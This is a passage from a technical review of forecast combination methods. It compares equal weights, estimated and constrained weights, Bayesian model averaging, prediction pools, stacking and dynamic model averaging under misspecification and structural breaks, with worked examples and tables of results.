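| Real personal income | 1.631 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Consumer prices | 2.064 | 0.952 | 1.011 | 0.883 | 1.005 |
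| Consumption price index | 1.516 | 0.879 | 1.124 | 0.866 | 1.014 |
| Industrial production | 1.539 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.175 | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.948 |

Ordinary regression did badly even with 40 years of data, because it had 119 weights to estimate. Both shrinkage methods beat the simple average for every series one month ahead, and Lee and Lee's boosting reduced the MSFE by 12 to 13 per cent for both price indexes and unemployment. Most of the gains shrank or disappeared at three months. When Lee and Lee applied boosting to Diebold and Shin's formulation, the gains were mostly smaller but steadier, and the MSFE was lower than the simple average's in 14 of the 15 combinations of series and horizon.

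Estimated weights can therefore beat equal ones, at least with a long record and many simple models. However, few forecasters have 480 months of past forecasts to estimate weights from, and the test period ends before the pandemic.

In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) set weights using experts' current forecasts as well as their past accuracy. The weights minimise the variance of the combined forecast, with a penalty based on each expert's record. They report better results than leading benchmarks for Walmart sales and macroeconomic series, including when experts join or leave and their records are incomplete.

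### What constraints on the weights do

Forecasters also limit estimation error by restricting the weights, usually to nonnegative values that add up to one. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) compare these constraints in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*.

- If the weights add up to one and each forecast has zero average error over the estimation sample, the combination does too. For weights estimated by regression, this rule also gives a variance no higher than unrestricted weights do, treating the forecasts as given.
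- If the weights are between zero and one, the combination's variance has an upper limit that grows with the number of forecasts. If they must also add up to one, the limit no longer has that multiplier. Without limits on the size of individual weights, there is no such guarantee.
- Ruling out negative weights can make some weights exactly zero. Requiring only that the weights add up to one generally does not.

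A tighter rule usually increases bias, because it may exclude the best weights. The results on variance limits concern the worst case, so they don't prove that a tighter rule gives a lower MSFE in any particular application.

Both rules can make the forecast less accurate. In the two-model example, raising the covariance from 0.5 to 1.1 changes the optimal weights to 1.33 and −0.33, which give a variance of 0.967. The negative weight helps because the models make nearly the same errors, so subtracting some of the worse forecast cancels part of them. If negative weights are not allowed, the best choice is to use only the better model, which has a variance of 1.

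Qian and colleagues' case of two omitted variables shows that requiring weights to add up to one can make forecasts worse. If the variables are uncorrelated and have means of zero, the best weights are 1 and 1, because the two forecasts add up to the full model's forecast. With coefficients and variances of 1, these weights have a risk of 1, compared with 1.5 for equal weights.

In simulations with 10,000 observations, Zou and colleagues found that unrestricted weights generally had the lowest mean squared forecast error. Tighter restrictions on the weights did better when the predictors had frequent extreme values and the models shared some predictors. Estimation error is small with so many observations, so the simulations probably understate how useful the restrictions are to someone with a few dozen past forecasts.

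### Choosing weights as a second selection problem

A forecaster who averages to avoid choosing a model may still have to choose a weighting method, and a method that works well for one series can do worse than the simple average for another. Lee and Lee tested twelve shrinkage methods on five series. For forecasts one month ahead, four different methods had the lowest MSFE on at least one series. The best method for the consumption price index reduced the MSFE by 18 per cent compared with the simple average, but raised it by 7 per cent for industrial production.

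With equal weights, the forecaster avoids this second choice, giving up whatever better weights might have gained but running no risk of estimating weights badly. This is worthwhile when the candidates are about equally accurate and the record is short, but not when some candidates are much worse than others and there are enough data to tell which.

The forecaster must still decide which models to include. In the case of two omitted variables, adding a third model whose only predictor is irrelevant raises the risk of the equal average from 1.5 to about 1.89, and adding a copy of one of the original models raises it to about 1.56. In simulations by Qian and colleagues, poor or redundant candidates also made the simple average less accurate but had almost no effect on AFTER.

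## Do Bayesian weights still hedge when no candidate model is true?

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) uses Bayes' theorem to turn each candidate's prior probability into a posterior probability, which becomes its weight, so forecasters don't have to choose a weighting method. This assumes that one of the candidates is true. If none is, the weights still protect the forecaster against a bad model, but they usually concentrate on a single candidate, so the forecaster loses whatever the others could have added.

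### Why the weights go to zero and one

If all K models have the same prior probability, the weight on model k is

w_k = m_k / (m₁ + … + m_K).

Here m_k is model k's marginal likelihood, the probability (or density) that the model gave to the data before anyone had seen them. Most models have unknown coefficients, so the forecaster averages this probability over their possible values, weighted by the prior distribution.

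The marginal likelihood is also a forecasting record. The probability of a whole series is the probability of its first value, times the probability of the second value given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so log m_k is the model's total log score from forecasting each observation with the ones before it. If S_A and S_B are the total log scores of two models, the ratio of their weights is

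w_A / w_B = exp(S_A − S_B).

Suppose model A's log score is 0.05 higher than model B's in an average quarter, so A typically gives the outcome a density about 5 per cent higher. After 20 quarters A leads by 1 and has 73 per cent of the weight. After 100 quarters it leads by 5 and has 99.3 per cent, and after 200 quarters B's weight is below 0.005 per cent.

With enough data, the lead per observation settles at the difference between the two models' Kullback-Leibler divergences from the true process. If the true density is g and the model's density is f, the divergence is

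D = expected value of [log g(y) − log f(y)],

where the outcomes y come from g. This is the log score that a forecaster loses, on average, by using the model instead of the truth. It is zero for the true model and positive for any other. When no candidate is true, the weight therefore goes to the one with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is large and other candidates are nearly as close. In the limit, as Yao and colleagues put it, BMA selects one model.

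The prior distributions of the coefficients also affect the weights, often by more than forecasters expect. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a coefficient is estimated to lie between −1 and 1. Increasing the scale of its prior from 10 to 100 hardly changes the model's forecasts, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. With a lead of 0.05 per quarter in log score, the model would need about 46 quarters to make up for that. Steel, who generally favours BMA, warns that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows.

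### What the weights protect against

BMA comes with a guarantee that does not require any of the models to be true. Suppose the forecaster starts with equal weights and updates them after every observation. The density that BMA gives to each new observation is then the sum of the marginal likelihoods including that observation, divided by the same sum without it. When we multiply these densities over the whole record, nearly everything cancels, which leaves

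total log score of BMA = log[(m₁ + … + m_K) / K].

With equal prior weights, the probability BMA assigns to the whole record is the average of the probabilities assigned by the K candidate models. That average can't exceed the largest of them and is at least 1/K of it, so BMA's total log score is at most log K below that of the best single model in hindsight, and never above it. With ten candidates, BMA can lose at most 2.3 over the entire record, whether the record has 50 observations or 5,000.

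This is a strong hedge against picking a bad model. A forecaster who always used the model with the best record so far would have no such guarantee, because models could repeatedly take the lead just before forecasting badly. But the formula also implies that BMA's total log score can't exceed that of the best candidate model. In Qian and colleagues' terms, BMA combines for adaptation but, by this measure, cannot combine for improvement. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to squared error.

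### Prediction pools

In *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, Geweke and Amisano (2012) instead choose the weights that give the weighted average of the models' predictive distributions the highest log score. They call this weighted average an optimal prediction pool.

Their simplest example has two fixed densities for a series of independent values. The first density is close to the truth most of the time, but it gives a probability below 0.001 to a range of outcomes that occurs about 5 per cent of the time. The second is worse overall, because it puts a quarter of its probability on outcomes that almost never happen. Over 100 observations, the first has an expected log score of −269.1 and the second −307.5. BMA then gives the second density a weight of 1.92 × 10⁻¹⁷.

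The best pool gives the second density a weight of 0.092, which raises the expected log score to −230.3. The true density would score −225.3, so the pool closes nearly nine-tenths of the gap between the better density and the truth. Such a small weight helps this much because reducing the first density's weight from 1 to 0.908 lowers the log score by at most 0.10 for any observation. Where the first density is close to zero, adding even 9 per cent of the second raises the score greatly. BMA does not take this gain into account because it evaluates each density separately, as an explanation of all the data.

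A pool of false models can score well below the true process. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) describes a series that has a mean of 1 after a positive value and −1 after a negative one. One model assumes a constant mean of at least 1, the other a constant mean of at most −1, and neither uses the previous value. Each has an expected log score of −1.974 per observation. The equally weighted pool scores −1.866 and the true process −1.419, so pooling closes only about a fifth of the gap between either model and the true process. Estimating the coefficients and the weights together raises the pool's score to −1.756, but no weighting of these two models can make up for leaving out the previous value.

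### Three macroeconomic models

Geweke and Amisano's 2012 paper also tests pools on seven US quarterly series, including output, inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They use three kinds of model that many central banks rely on:

- a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives its forecasts from assumptions about how households and firms behave
- a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each series from recent values of all seven
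- a dynamic factor model, which summarises these and five further series with three common factors.

Each model forecast every quarter from early 1966 to late 2010 using only earlier data. The table gives the mean log score per quarter. The weights in the last row are the best for each period, known only in hindsight.

| Forecast | 1966–2010 | 1966–84 | 1985–2007 | 2008–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
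| Factor model | −6.1065 | −7.1169 | −4.8089 | −9.0647 |
| VAR | −6.2945 | −8.0163 | −4.4767 | −8.9459 |
| DSGE model | −6.1866 | −7.3596 | −4.7604 | −8.9153 |
| Equal weights | −5.8028 | −6.8530 | −4.4933 | −8.6604 |
| Weights fitted in hindsight | −5.8008 | −6.8178 | −4.3879 | −8.6498 |

Over the whole period, equal weights beat the best single model by 0.30 per quarter, which means they gave the actual outcomes a density about 35 per cent higher, on a geometric average. Fitting the weights in hindsight added only another 0.002. Geweke and Amisano explain that a model contributes most when it first enters a pool, because it then covers outcomes to which the pool had given almost no probability. After that, changing its weight makes little difference.

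However, the VAR alone scored slightly higher than equal weights from 1985 to 2007, the long calm period economists call the Great Moderation. But a forecaster in 1985 had no obvious reason to choose the VAR, which had by far the worst record up to then.

From the early 1970s, BMA gave essentially all the weight to the factor model, which was the worst of the three between 1985 and 2007. BMA's mean log score for those years must have been close to the factor model's −4.81, compared with −4.49 for equal weights. Over the whole period, the formula above gives BMA a mean log score of about −6.113, which is only 0.006 below the best single model, as guaranteed, but 0.31 below equal weights.

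These log scores evaluate the joint distribution of all seven series, so they don't show how much more accurate the point forecasts were. Much of the gain may come from outcomes to which each model alone would have assigned almost no probability.

### Daily share returns

The 2009 paper gives pools a longer test, on 7,324 daily returns of the S&P 500 share index from December 1976 to December 2005. Six models forecast each day's return from the previous 1,250 trading days. Three of them mattered in the end:

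- t-GARCH, in which volatility depends on recent returns and large shocks are fairly common
- EGARCH, in which a fall in prices can affect volatility differently from a rise
- a Markov mixture model, in which the market moves between hidden states.

| Forecast | Total log score |
|---|---|
| t-GARCH, the best single model | −9317.50 |
| Markov mixture | −9336.60 |
| EGARCH | −9549.41 |
| Pool of all six, weights fitted in hindsight | −9264.83 |
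| Pool of all six, weights updated daily | −9267.82 |
| Equal weights on the three models above | −9265.62 |

Only the fifth row shows a result that a forecaster could have achieved without hindsight. It beats the best single model in hindsight by about 50 points and trails the hindsight weights by only 3. Equal weights did better, but choosing which three models to include required hindsight. A lead of 50 points is overwhelming evidence that the pool is better, but over so many days it means the pool's density was only about 0.7 per cent higher on an average day.

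A model's own score was a poor guide to its value in the pool. EGARCH scored 232 points lower than t-GARCH, so Bayesian odds would have given it no weight. Yet removing EGARCH from the hindsight pool lowered the pool's score by 19 points, compared with only 16 for removing t-GARCH. The best two-model pool did not include t-GARCH.

Durham and Geweke (2014) also assumed that every candidate model was false, and pooled models that draw on three sources of information about S&P 500 volatility: daily returns, intraday returns and option prices. The optimal pools gave substantial weight to all three sources, and their prediction probabilities were up to 5.29 per cent higher than those of conventional models.

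### Stacking

Stacking applies the same idea to data that need not be in time order. As in jackknife averaging, each model predicts each observation from a fit to all the other observations. Yao and colleagues extend stacking from point forecasts to whole predictive distributions. They choose the non-negative weights, summing to one, that maximize the total log score of the averaged densities.

Refitting every model for every observation would take a long time, but reweighting the results of a single fit of each model can approximate the refits. The approximation tends to be poor when there are fewer than five observations per parameter, which can make the model weights unstable in small samples.

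In the first simulation, the data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with the same variance and whole-number means from 1 to 8. The candidate centred on 3 is closest to the true distribution, with a divergence of 0.08, followed by the one centred on 4, with a divergence of 0.18. The closest candidate's log-likelihood lead over the second therefore grows by 0.10 per observation, on average. After 50 observations, the expected lead corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1. BMA then forecasts about 3, which is 0.4 too low, and more data only concentrates the weight further on that candidate.

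Stacking gives weight to both neighbouring models. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the distributions centred on 3 and 4, for example, the average has the correct mean of 3.4, though its variance of 1.24 is slightly too large. Its divergence from the true distribution is about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the best single model. In the simulations, stacking had a higher log score than BMA except in extremely small samples, and it also had a lower squared error.

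Yao and colleagues then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added copies of the distribution centred on 4. Each copy gets its own prior probability, so BMA moved towards 4 and its forecasts got worse. With 15 observations, the better model's expected lead is small enough for five copies to outweigh it. Equal weights have the same weakness, but stacking does not, because adding a copy does not change the set of distributions the weighted average can produce.

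The second simulation is closer to a real regression problem. The outcome depends weakly on 15 variables, and each of the 15 candidate models uses only one of them. With samples of 5 to 200 observations, stacking had the best log score at nearly every size. BMA always beat selecting a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew and the weights concentrated on one candidate.

Yao and colleagues also tried 15 nested regressions, the largest of which was true. With plenty of data, almost every method found the true model except BMA and selection by marginal likelihood. They attribute this to the priors on the coefficients. So even when the true model is on the list, BMA needs sensible priors to work well in samples of ordinary size.

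### Overconfident probabilities

So far the weights have gone to the closest model, which is the best single choice, but in smaller samples nearly all the weight can go to a worse one. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, explain this with a fair coin. One model puts the chance of heads at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, so the two are equally wrong. Each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds on the second model by 1.5, and an excess of 12 gives it more than 99 per cent of the weight. In about 73 per cent of datasets of 1,000 tosses, one model or the other gets more than 99 per cent, and which one it is depends only on chance. With a million tosses, this happens in 99 per cent of datasets. Averaging the two models equally would put the chance of heads at 0.5, which is correct.

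Yang and Zhu then replace 0.4 with 0.42, which makes the first model slightly less wrong, so with unlimited data it would be certain to get all the weight. But with 1,000 tosses, the worse model gets more than 99 per cent of the weight in 14.8 per cent of datasets. The better model's expected lead in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the random variation in that lead grows with the square root, so the variation is larger at first. After 1,000 tosses the expected lead is 7.4 and its standard deviation is 11.5. Leads of 5 or 10 for the worse model are therefore quite likely, and either gives it nearly all the weight. The chance of such a mistake stays above 1 per cent until there are more than 11,000 tosses.

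The problem does not arise if both models are wrong in the same direction. When the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, the expected lead after 1,000 tosses is again 7.4, but its standard deviation is only 1.3, so the better model is nearly always ahead. Averaging cannot help here, since any average of 0.4 and 0.42 is further from 0.5 than 0.42 is. In the coin example, Bayesian weights are therefore least reliable when averaging would help most.

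*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) finds something similar in linear regressions. The log odds between two models vary more from sample to sample if the models approximate the truth in very different ways, if they are flexible and share few terms, or if they underestimate the noise. Nested regressions share most of their terms, so their log odds should vary less.

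Oelrich and colleagues also re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a DSGE model by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters. One version had a posterior probability of 0.99, but Smets and Wouters continued with the basic version, which had a probability of 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues drew 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of the original series, and recalculated the probabilities for each. In 35 per cent of the datasets, one version had a probability above 0.99, and five different versions reached that level across the datasets.

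One remedy is to average the posterior probabilities over many resampled datasets. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, recommend using about 100. In their example, the better model's expected lead is twice the lead's standard deviation, and ordinary posterior probabilities overwhelmingly favour the worse model in about 1 dataset in 50. After averaging, the better model's probability falls below 10 per cent in fewer than 7 datasets in 100,000. If two models are equally wrong and the resampled datasets are small enough compared with the original, each model's weight approaches one-half.

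Resampling makes the weights much steadier, and for the fair coin it would produce the ideal forecast. But unlike stacking, it does not optimize the combination of models, and a clearly superior model will still get all the weight. The theory also assumes independent observations, so forecasters of time series would need to adapt it.

Even the rule that the weight eventually goes to the closest model has exceptions. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted regressions that wrongly assumed constant noise variance to simulated data. As the sample grew, the posterior shifted to increasingly large models, which were also increasingly bad.

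### The case for Bayesian averaging

If the data came from one of the candidate models, with that model and its coefficients drawn at random from the forecaster's prior distribution, no method would have a lower expected squared error or a higher expected log score than BMA. Steel also defends BMA on practical grounds, such as its easily interpreted weights and efficient algorithms for very long lists of models.

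*Bayesian model averaging of risk set probabilities using a geometric representation* (2026), like many other papers, repeats the claim that BMA predicts better than any single model, citing a 1994 result by David Madigan and Adrian Raftery. The claim is about expected performance when the assumptions hold, so it is consistent with the fact that BMA's total log score cannot exceed that of the best single model in hindsight.

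The statistician Edward George argued in 1999 that BMA also suits cases in which every candidate is wrong. Steel quotes his reasoning that averages of models form a richer class than the models themselves, so BMA "can better approximate models outside the model class". George was comparing BMA with single selected models, and the 15 one-variable regressions support that comparison. But the richer class is of little use once nearly all the weight is on one candidate, and BMA is not designed to find the best average in that class.

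Steel also answers the objection that it makes no sense to assign probabilities to models known to be false. Steel reads a model's prior probability as a belief that the model will be a useful proxy for the real process. This seems a reasonable way to justify the starting weights, though it doesn't change how quickly the data push them towards zero and one.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as BMA. Raftery and Yingye Zheng defended it with general theory, simulations and tests of predictive accuracy. Hjort and Claeskens concede that they had paid too little attention to this evidence, but reply that BMA is a large family of methods, some better than others. They also object that BMA mixes the conflicting prior opinions that candidate models often imply about the quantity of interest.

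Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid averaging by building one larger model that includes all the candidates as special cases. Riha et al. (2026) provide some support for this in *To select or not to select*, where they simulated a choice between a true model with one effect and a model with only a constant. Over the range of effect sizes they tested, using the larger model had the best expected performance, ahead of BMA, stacking and two selection rules, though it could overfit when the effect was small. Selecting by Bayes factor, the ratio of the marginal likelihoods, was particularly prone to large losses. Yao and colleagues found, however, that a larger model fitting three one-variable regressions jointly as a mixture did worse than averaging them when there were 50 observations or fewer, and took about 30 times as long.

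### Models written by software

Forecasters can now generate hundreds of candidate models automatically, and few are likely to be true. Some software already averages over models without the user noticing. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024) studies programs that describe a statistical model and can branch at random. Each path through such a program is a separate model, and the standard calculation weights the paths by BMA. Stacking produced more stable weights and better predictions than BMA. Equal weights also beat BMA in some cases, but did very badly in others because some paths were poor models.

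In the Large Language Bayes system, a language model writes the candidate models from a description of the problem. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replaced the system's BMA weights with a form of stacking. They tested this on three tasks, which were to predict US counties' annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each task, they had a language model write 250 programs, and they used 20 counties to fit the models and 10 to test them.

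| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test log score, BMA | Test log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 1.000 | 0.759 and 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland floods | 1.000 | 0.588 and 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 0.998 | 0.666 and 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put practically all the weight on one program each time, after seeing only 20 counties. Stacking divided the weight between two programs, and for hurricanes it gave none to the one BMA had chosen. Bhide and colleagues think the more even weights better express uncertainty about the models, but the two methods' test scores on these tasks were nearly identical. Ten test counties are too few to reveal a small gain in accuracy, and if the programs with most of the weight make similar predictions, changing the weights can improve accuracy only slightly.

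## Does averaging help when the process being forecast changes?

Estimated and Bayesian weights both depend on past accuracy, which is a good guide to future accuracy only while the process stays the same. Economists call a lasting change in the process a structural break. A deterministic shift is a break in the mean or trend of a series, such as a permanent fall in average growth from 3 to 2 per cent. Hendry and Clements concentrate on deterministic shifts because they cause forecasters the most trouble.

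Suppose a series varies randomly around a mean of 2, with a noise variance of 1, and then the mean jumps to 5. One model always forecasts the old mean, and the other forecasts the most recent value. The table gives the expected squared errors.

| Period | Old mean | Last value | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 40 periods before the shift | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| The period of the shift | 10 | 11 | 10.25 |
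| Each of the next 6 periods | 10 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Total for 47 periods | 110 | 103 | 81.25 |

Before the shift, the old mean is the better forecast, and the optimal weight on the last value is zero. In the period of the shift, both models miss the jump of 3, so averaging doesn't help. After that, only the old mean misses it. But a forecaster who uses the model with the better record so far would typically stay with the old mean for all 47 periods, because its 40 good periods still outweigh the recent bad ones. Weights fitted to the whole record adjust slowly for the same reason.

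The equal average is never the best forecast in any period, yet over the whole span it beats even the best single model chosen in hindsight. But if the mean stays at 5, the last-value model overtakes the average after another 15 periods. The first model would also gradually improve if the forecaster re-estimated the mean.

### Shifts that only one model picks up

In the second half of their paper, Hendry and Clements return to the two investigators who each omit a variable that the other uses. The outcome y still depends on w and z with unchanged coefficients, but the mean of z shifts just before the forecast. If w and z are uncorrelated, the model with z captures the whole effect of the shift and the model with w misses it.

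As before, omitting w costs 1 and omitting z costs k. If s is the square of the shift's effect on y, the expected losses, leaving out noise, are

- k + s for the model with w,
- 1 for the model with z,
- (1 + k + s)/4 for the equal average.

The average beats both models whenever k + s is between 1/3 and 3. The next table uses k = 0.2 again. The fitted weights are the ones that were best before the shift, and they put one-sixth of the weight on the model with z.

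| Squared effect of the shift (s) | Model with w | Model with z | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4.20 | 1 | 2.94 | 1.30 |

Equal weights beat the fitted ones once s is above 0.3, because the fitted weights favour the model with w, whose good record came from a period when z was stable. If w shifts later, the ranking reverses again. Hendry and Clements argue that the average can therefore beat every individual model over repeated episodes, as each model goes from forecasting well to forecasting badly. A model may have a large weight only because the kind of shift that would ruin its forecasts has not happened yet.

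This also affects which models to keep. Economists say that one model encompasses another if the second adds nothing useful to the first's forecasts, as the last value added nothing to the old mean before the jump. If the process is stable, the forecaster can drop the second model. Hendry and Clements point out that the second model may forecast best after a shift, so no general rule can justify dropping it.

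The theory was checked on 50,000 simulated samples for each of several settings. The table gives the mean squared forecast errors (MSFEs) when the models are fitted to 20 observations. In the two rows with zero correlation, w varies less.

| Correlation of w and z | Shift in z (standard deviations) | Model with w | Model with z | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
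| 0.75 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.52 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 4.64 | 6.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 1.28 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 2 | 5.25 | 1.47 | 1.83 | 1.76 |
| −0.75 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.54 | 1.49 | 1.94 |

With a correlation of 0.75, the shift makes both models much less accurate but hardly affects the accuracy of their average forecast. As in the earlier simulation, the model with z has a coefficient of about 2.1 instead of 1. When z rises by 1, y also rises by 1, but this model's forecast rises by about 2.1 and the forecast from the model with w does not change. The first forecast is then about 1 too high and the second 1 too low, so the errors nearly cancel when averaged.

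In the last two rows, equal averaging does not beat the better model. With no correlation and a large shift, the model with z does better alone because averaging brings in half of the other model's large error. With a negative correlation, the coefficient on z is close to zero, so neither model reacts to the shift and both forecasts are about 1 too low. The equal average then beats only the worse model. Fitted weights did better than equal weights in that row, and also in a setting where w and z had a correlation of 0.75 and shifted in opposite directions. In that setting, the MSFE was 0.68 with fitted weights, 1.37 with equal weights and 10.95 for the better model.

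### Shifts that every model misses

Hendry and Clements warn that when an unexpected break occurs during the forecast period, most forecasts fail in the same direction. Averaging is then unlikely to improve much on the best one. In one of their simulations, the intercept of y itself rises by 0.8 for the last 5 of the 20 observations, with w and z again correlated at 0.75. Every forecast is about 0.61 too low on average. The MSFE of the better model rises from 0.63 to 1.04 and that of the equal average from 0.29 to 0.68. Averaging still reduces the MSFE by about as much as before, but it removes none of the squared bias of 0.37 that the shift added.

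*Forecasting in the presence of instabilities* (Rossi, 2019) reports that the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters both predicted too little US inflation in the 1970s, when oil prices rose unexpectedly, and too much for two decades after 1980. Both also badly underestimated the recession of 2007 to 2009. Averaging their forecasts would not have avoided these errors, because both were wrong in the same direction each time.

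Some models also keep forecasting badly long after a break. Equilibrium-correction models, which are common in macroeconomics, assume that a series tends to return to a long-run relationship with other variables. If that relationship shifts, these models keep forecasting a return to the old level, as the old mean did in the first example. Models that forecast the change from one period to the next recover faster. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, treat unnoticed misspecification and unexpected shifts as normal in economic forecasting, and look for methods that are more robust to both. A forecaster who wants protection against shifts should probably include at least one such method in the average, even if its record in calm periods is mediocre.

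### How much of the gain comes from breaks?

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and between countries, and on average they did worse than a simple autoregression. Combinations of these forecasts often beat the autoregression. The combinations that reacted least to recent performance, such as the mean, did best, which Stock and Watson found hard to explain if the process is stable.

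Breaks are an obvious possible explanation for the advantage of averaging, and Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, tested how much of it they explain. They used US quarterly data for 1959 to 1999 and forecast each series with autoregressions, most of which included one other series as a predictor. The average forecast had a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) 0.844 times that of the "previous best" model, the one with the best record up to each date. They then repeated the comparison in simulated economies where a few common factors drive all the series.

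| Data | MSFE of the average relative to the previous best model |
|---|---|
| Actual US series | 0.844 |
| Simulated, no breaks | 0.97 |
| Simulated, breaks in how series respond to the factors | about 0.93 |

Breaks of this kind therefore explain roughly a third of the difference between the actual data and a stable simulation. Breaks in how the factors evolve also helped somewhat, but breaks in the factors' variances did not. Aiolfi and colleagues conclude that instability can be only part of the reason averaging beats selection. The simulated economies changed state every five quarters on average, so the results may not apply to rare, lasting shifts.

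They also derive how often the process must change for the average of two models to beat both. Suppose y follows one factor with probability p and another factor the rest of the time, and each model uses only one of them. If the factors are equally variable, uncorrelated and measured without error, the average beats both models when p is between about 37 and 63 per cent. Outside that range, the model that uses the more frequent factor does better alone. At 50 per cent, each model has an MSFE of 0.75 times the variance of y, and the average has an MSFE of 0.625 times the variance.

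Surveys might be a good hedge against breaks because economists can react to news, such as an announced policy change, before it appears in the data. Aiolfi and colleagues compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with four kinds of time-series model on 14 US variables, forecasting one to four quarters ahead from 1989 to 2006. The average survey forecast beat all four models in 36 of 56 cases. The economists also had information that the models lacked, so this does not show that averaging was responsible. The result also depended on the data used, since the average survey forecast did best in only 25 cases when the sample began in 1986 instead of 1981.

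An equal average of the survey and all four models beat the survey alone in only 18 of the 56 cases, but it beat a combination with estimated weights in 38. Aiolfi and colleagues still consider averaging a relatively safe choice, because equal averages rarely did very badly. The neural network, by contrast, had a root mean squared error five times that of a simple autoregression when forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead.

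Rossi's review finds that the predictability of exchange rates, share returns, inflation and output growth changes over time. Most models that had predicted the US equity premium well, especially during the oil shocks of the early 1970s, later did worse than the historical mean. Some predictability may vanish because investors exploit it. One study found that certain trading rules stopped working shortly after they were published.

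Rossi recommends testing directly for changes in forecasting performance, because breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for such changes. In the example of the two investigators, a rise in the variance of z would make the model with w forecast worse even if no coefficient changed.

### Letting the weights move

Forecasters can also respond to breaks by giving recent accuracy more influence on the weights. Dynamic model averaging, which Adrian Raftery and colleagues proposed in 2010, does this with a small change to BMA. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series*, describe the steps:

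1. Multiply each model's weight by the density it gave to the latest outcome, and rescale the weights to add up to one. This is the ordinary BMA update.
2. Raise each weight to the power α, a number between zero and one, and rescale again.

The second step pulls the weights towards equality after every observation, so old scores gradually lose influence. With α = 1 the method is BMA, and as α approaches zero the weights become equal. A score from 11 periods before the latest one counts 31 per cent as much as the latest if α is 0.9, and 2 per cent as much if α is 0.7.

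In the earlier example, where model A's log score exceeded model B's by 0.05 per quarter, BMA gave A 99.3 per cent of the weight after 100 quarters. Under dynamic model averaging with α = 0.9, A's weight would instead settle at about 61 per cent. If B then became better by the same margin, BMA would need another 100 quarters to equalise the weights, while dynamic model averaging would need 7. Discounting also stops the weights from concentrating on a slightly better model.

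However, the forecaster has to choose α. A low value lets the weights adapt quickly but makes them noisy, because they depend on a few recent forecasts. With α = 0.9, all past scores together count for about ten times as much as the latest one. More data do not reduce this noise, because the method keeps discounting old data as new data arrive.

Bernaciak and Griffin's loss discounting framework uses the data to choose the discount factor, α. The first layer runs dynamic model averaging with several values of α. The second layer scores the resulting forecasts and averages or selects among them, again giving recent scores more influence. The effective α can then fall after a break and rise again in calm periods. Forecasters can replace the log score with another measure, such as the profit from a trading strategy.

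In Bernaciak and Griffin's simulations, this averaging method beat the others they tested and was less sensitive to its settings than dynamic model averaging. It also did better at forecasting exchange rates, combining 32 to 2,048 forecasts in each period. They use their test on US inflation, which had only four models, to illustrate the method's limitations.

Other evidence is less favourable to moving weights. Aiolfi and colleagues note that the gains from such weights have "generally proved elusive", and Stock and Watson's best combinations were those that reacted least to recent performance. These results are compatible with Bernaciak and Griffin's if breaks are common but hard to exploit. Moving weights help if the new ranking of models lasts long enough for the forecaster to detect and benefit from it. If the best model changes every few quarters, the weights may favour each model just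 as its advantage ends, and equal weights are safer.

### Correcting errors that persist

When a shift makes forecasts too low period after period, correcting the forecasts may work better than changing the weights. Hendry and Clements show this with the British utilities data. They recalculated both trends so that each forecast started from last year's actual output. The straight line then added the average past change, and the exponential trend applied the average past growth rate. The sum of squared errors fell from 263.3 to 73.9 for the straight line and from 84.4 to 59.0 for the exponential. The corrected exponential trend alone beat every combination they tried.

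Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, apply a similar correction to the average itself, starting with the airline data of Bates and Granger. The two methods forecast passenger miles for each month of 1953, and their equal average was too low in March and April, then too high every month from May to December. The correlation between one month's error and the next was about 0.54, so Liu and Vasnev add half of each month's error to the next month's forecast. In March the average was 21 too low, so they raised the April forecast by 10.5, which cut the April error from 20 to 9.5.

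| Forecast of airline passenger miles, 1953 | MSFE |
|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 196 |
| Box-Jenkins model | 188 |
| Equal average | 150 |
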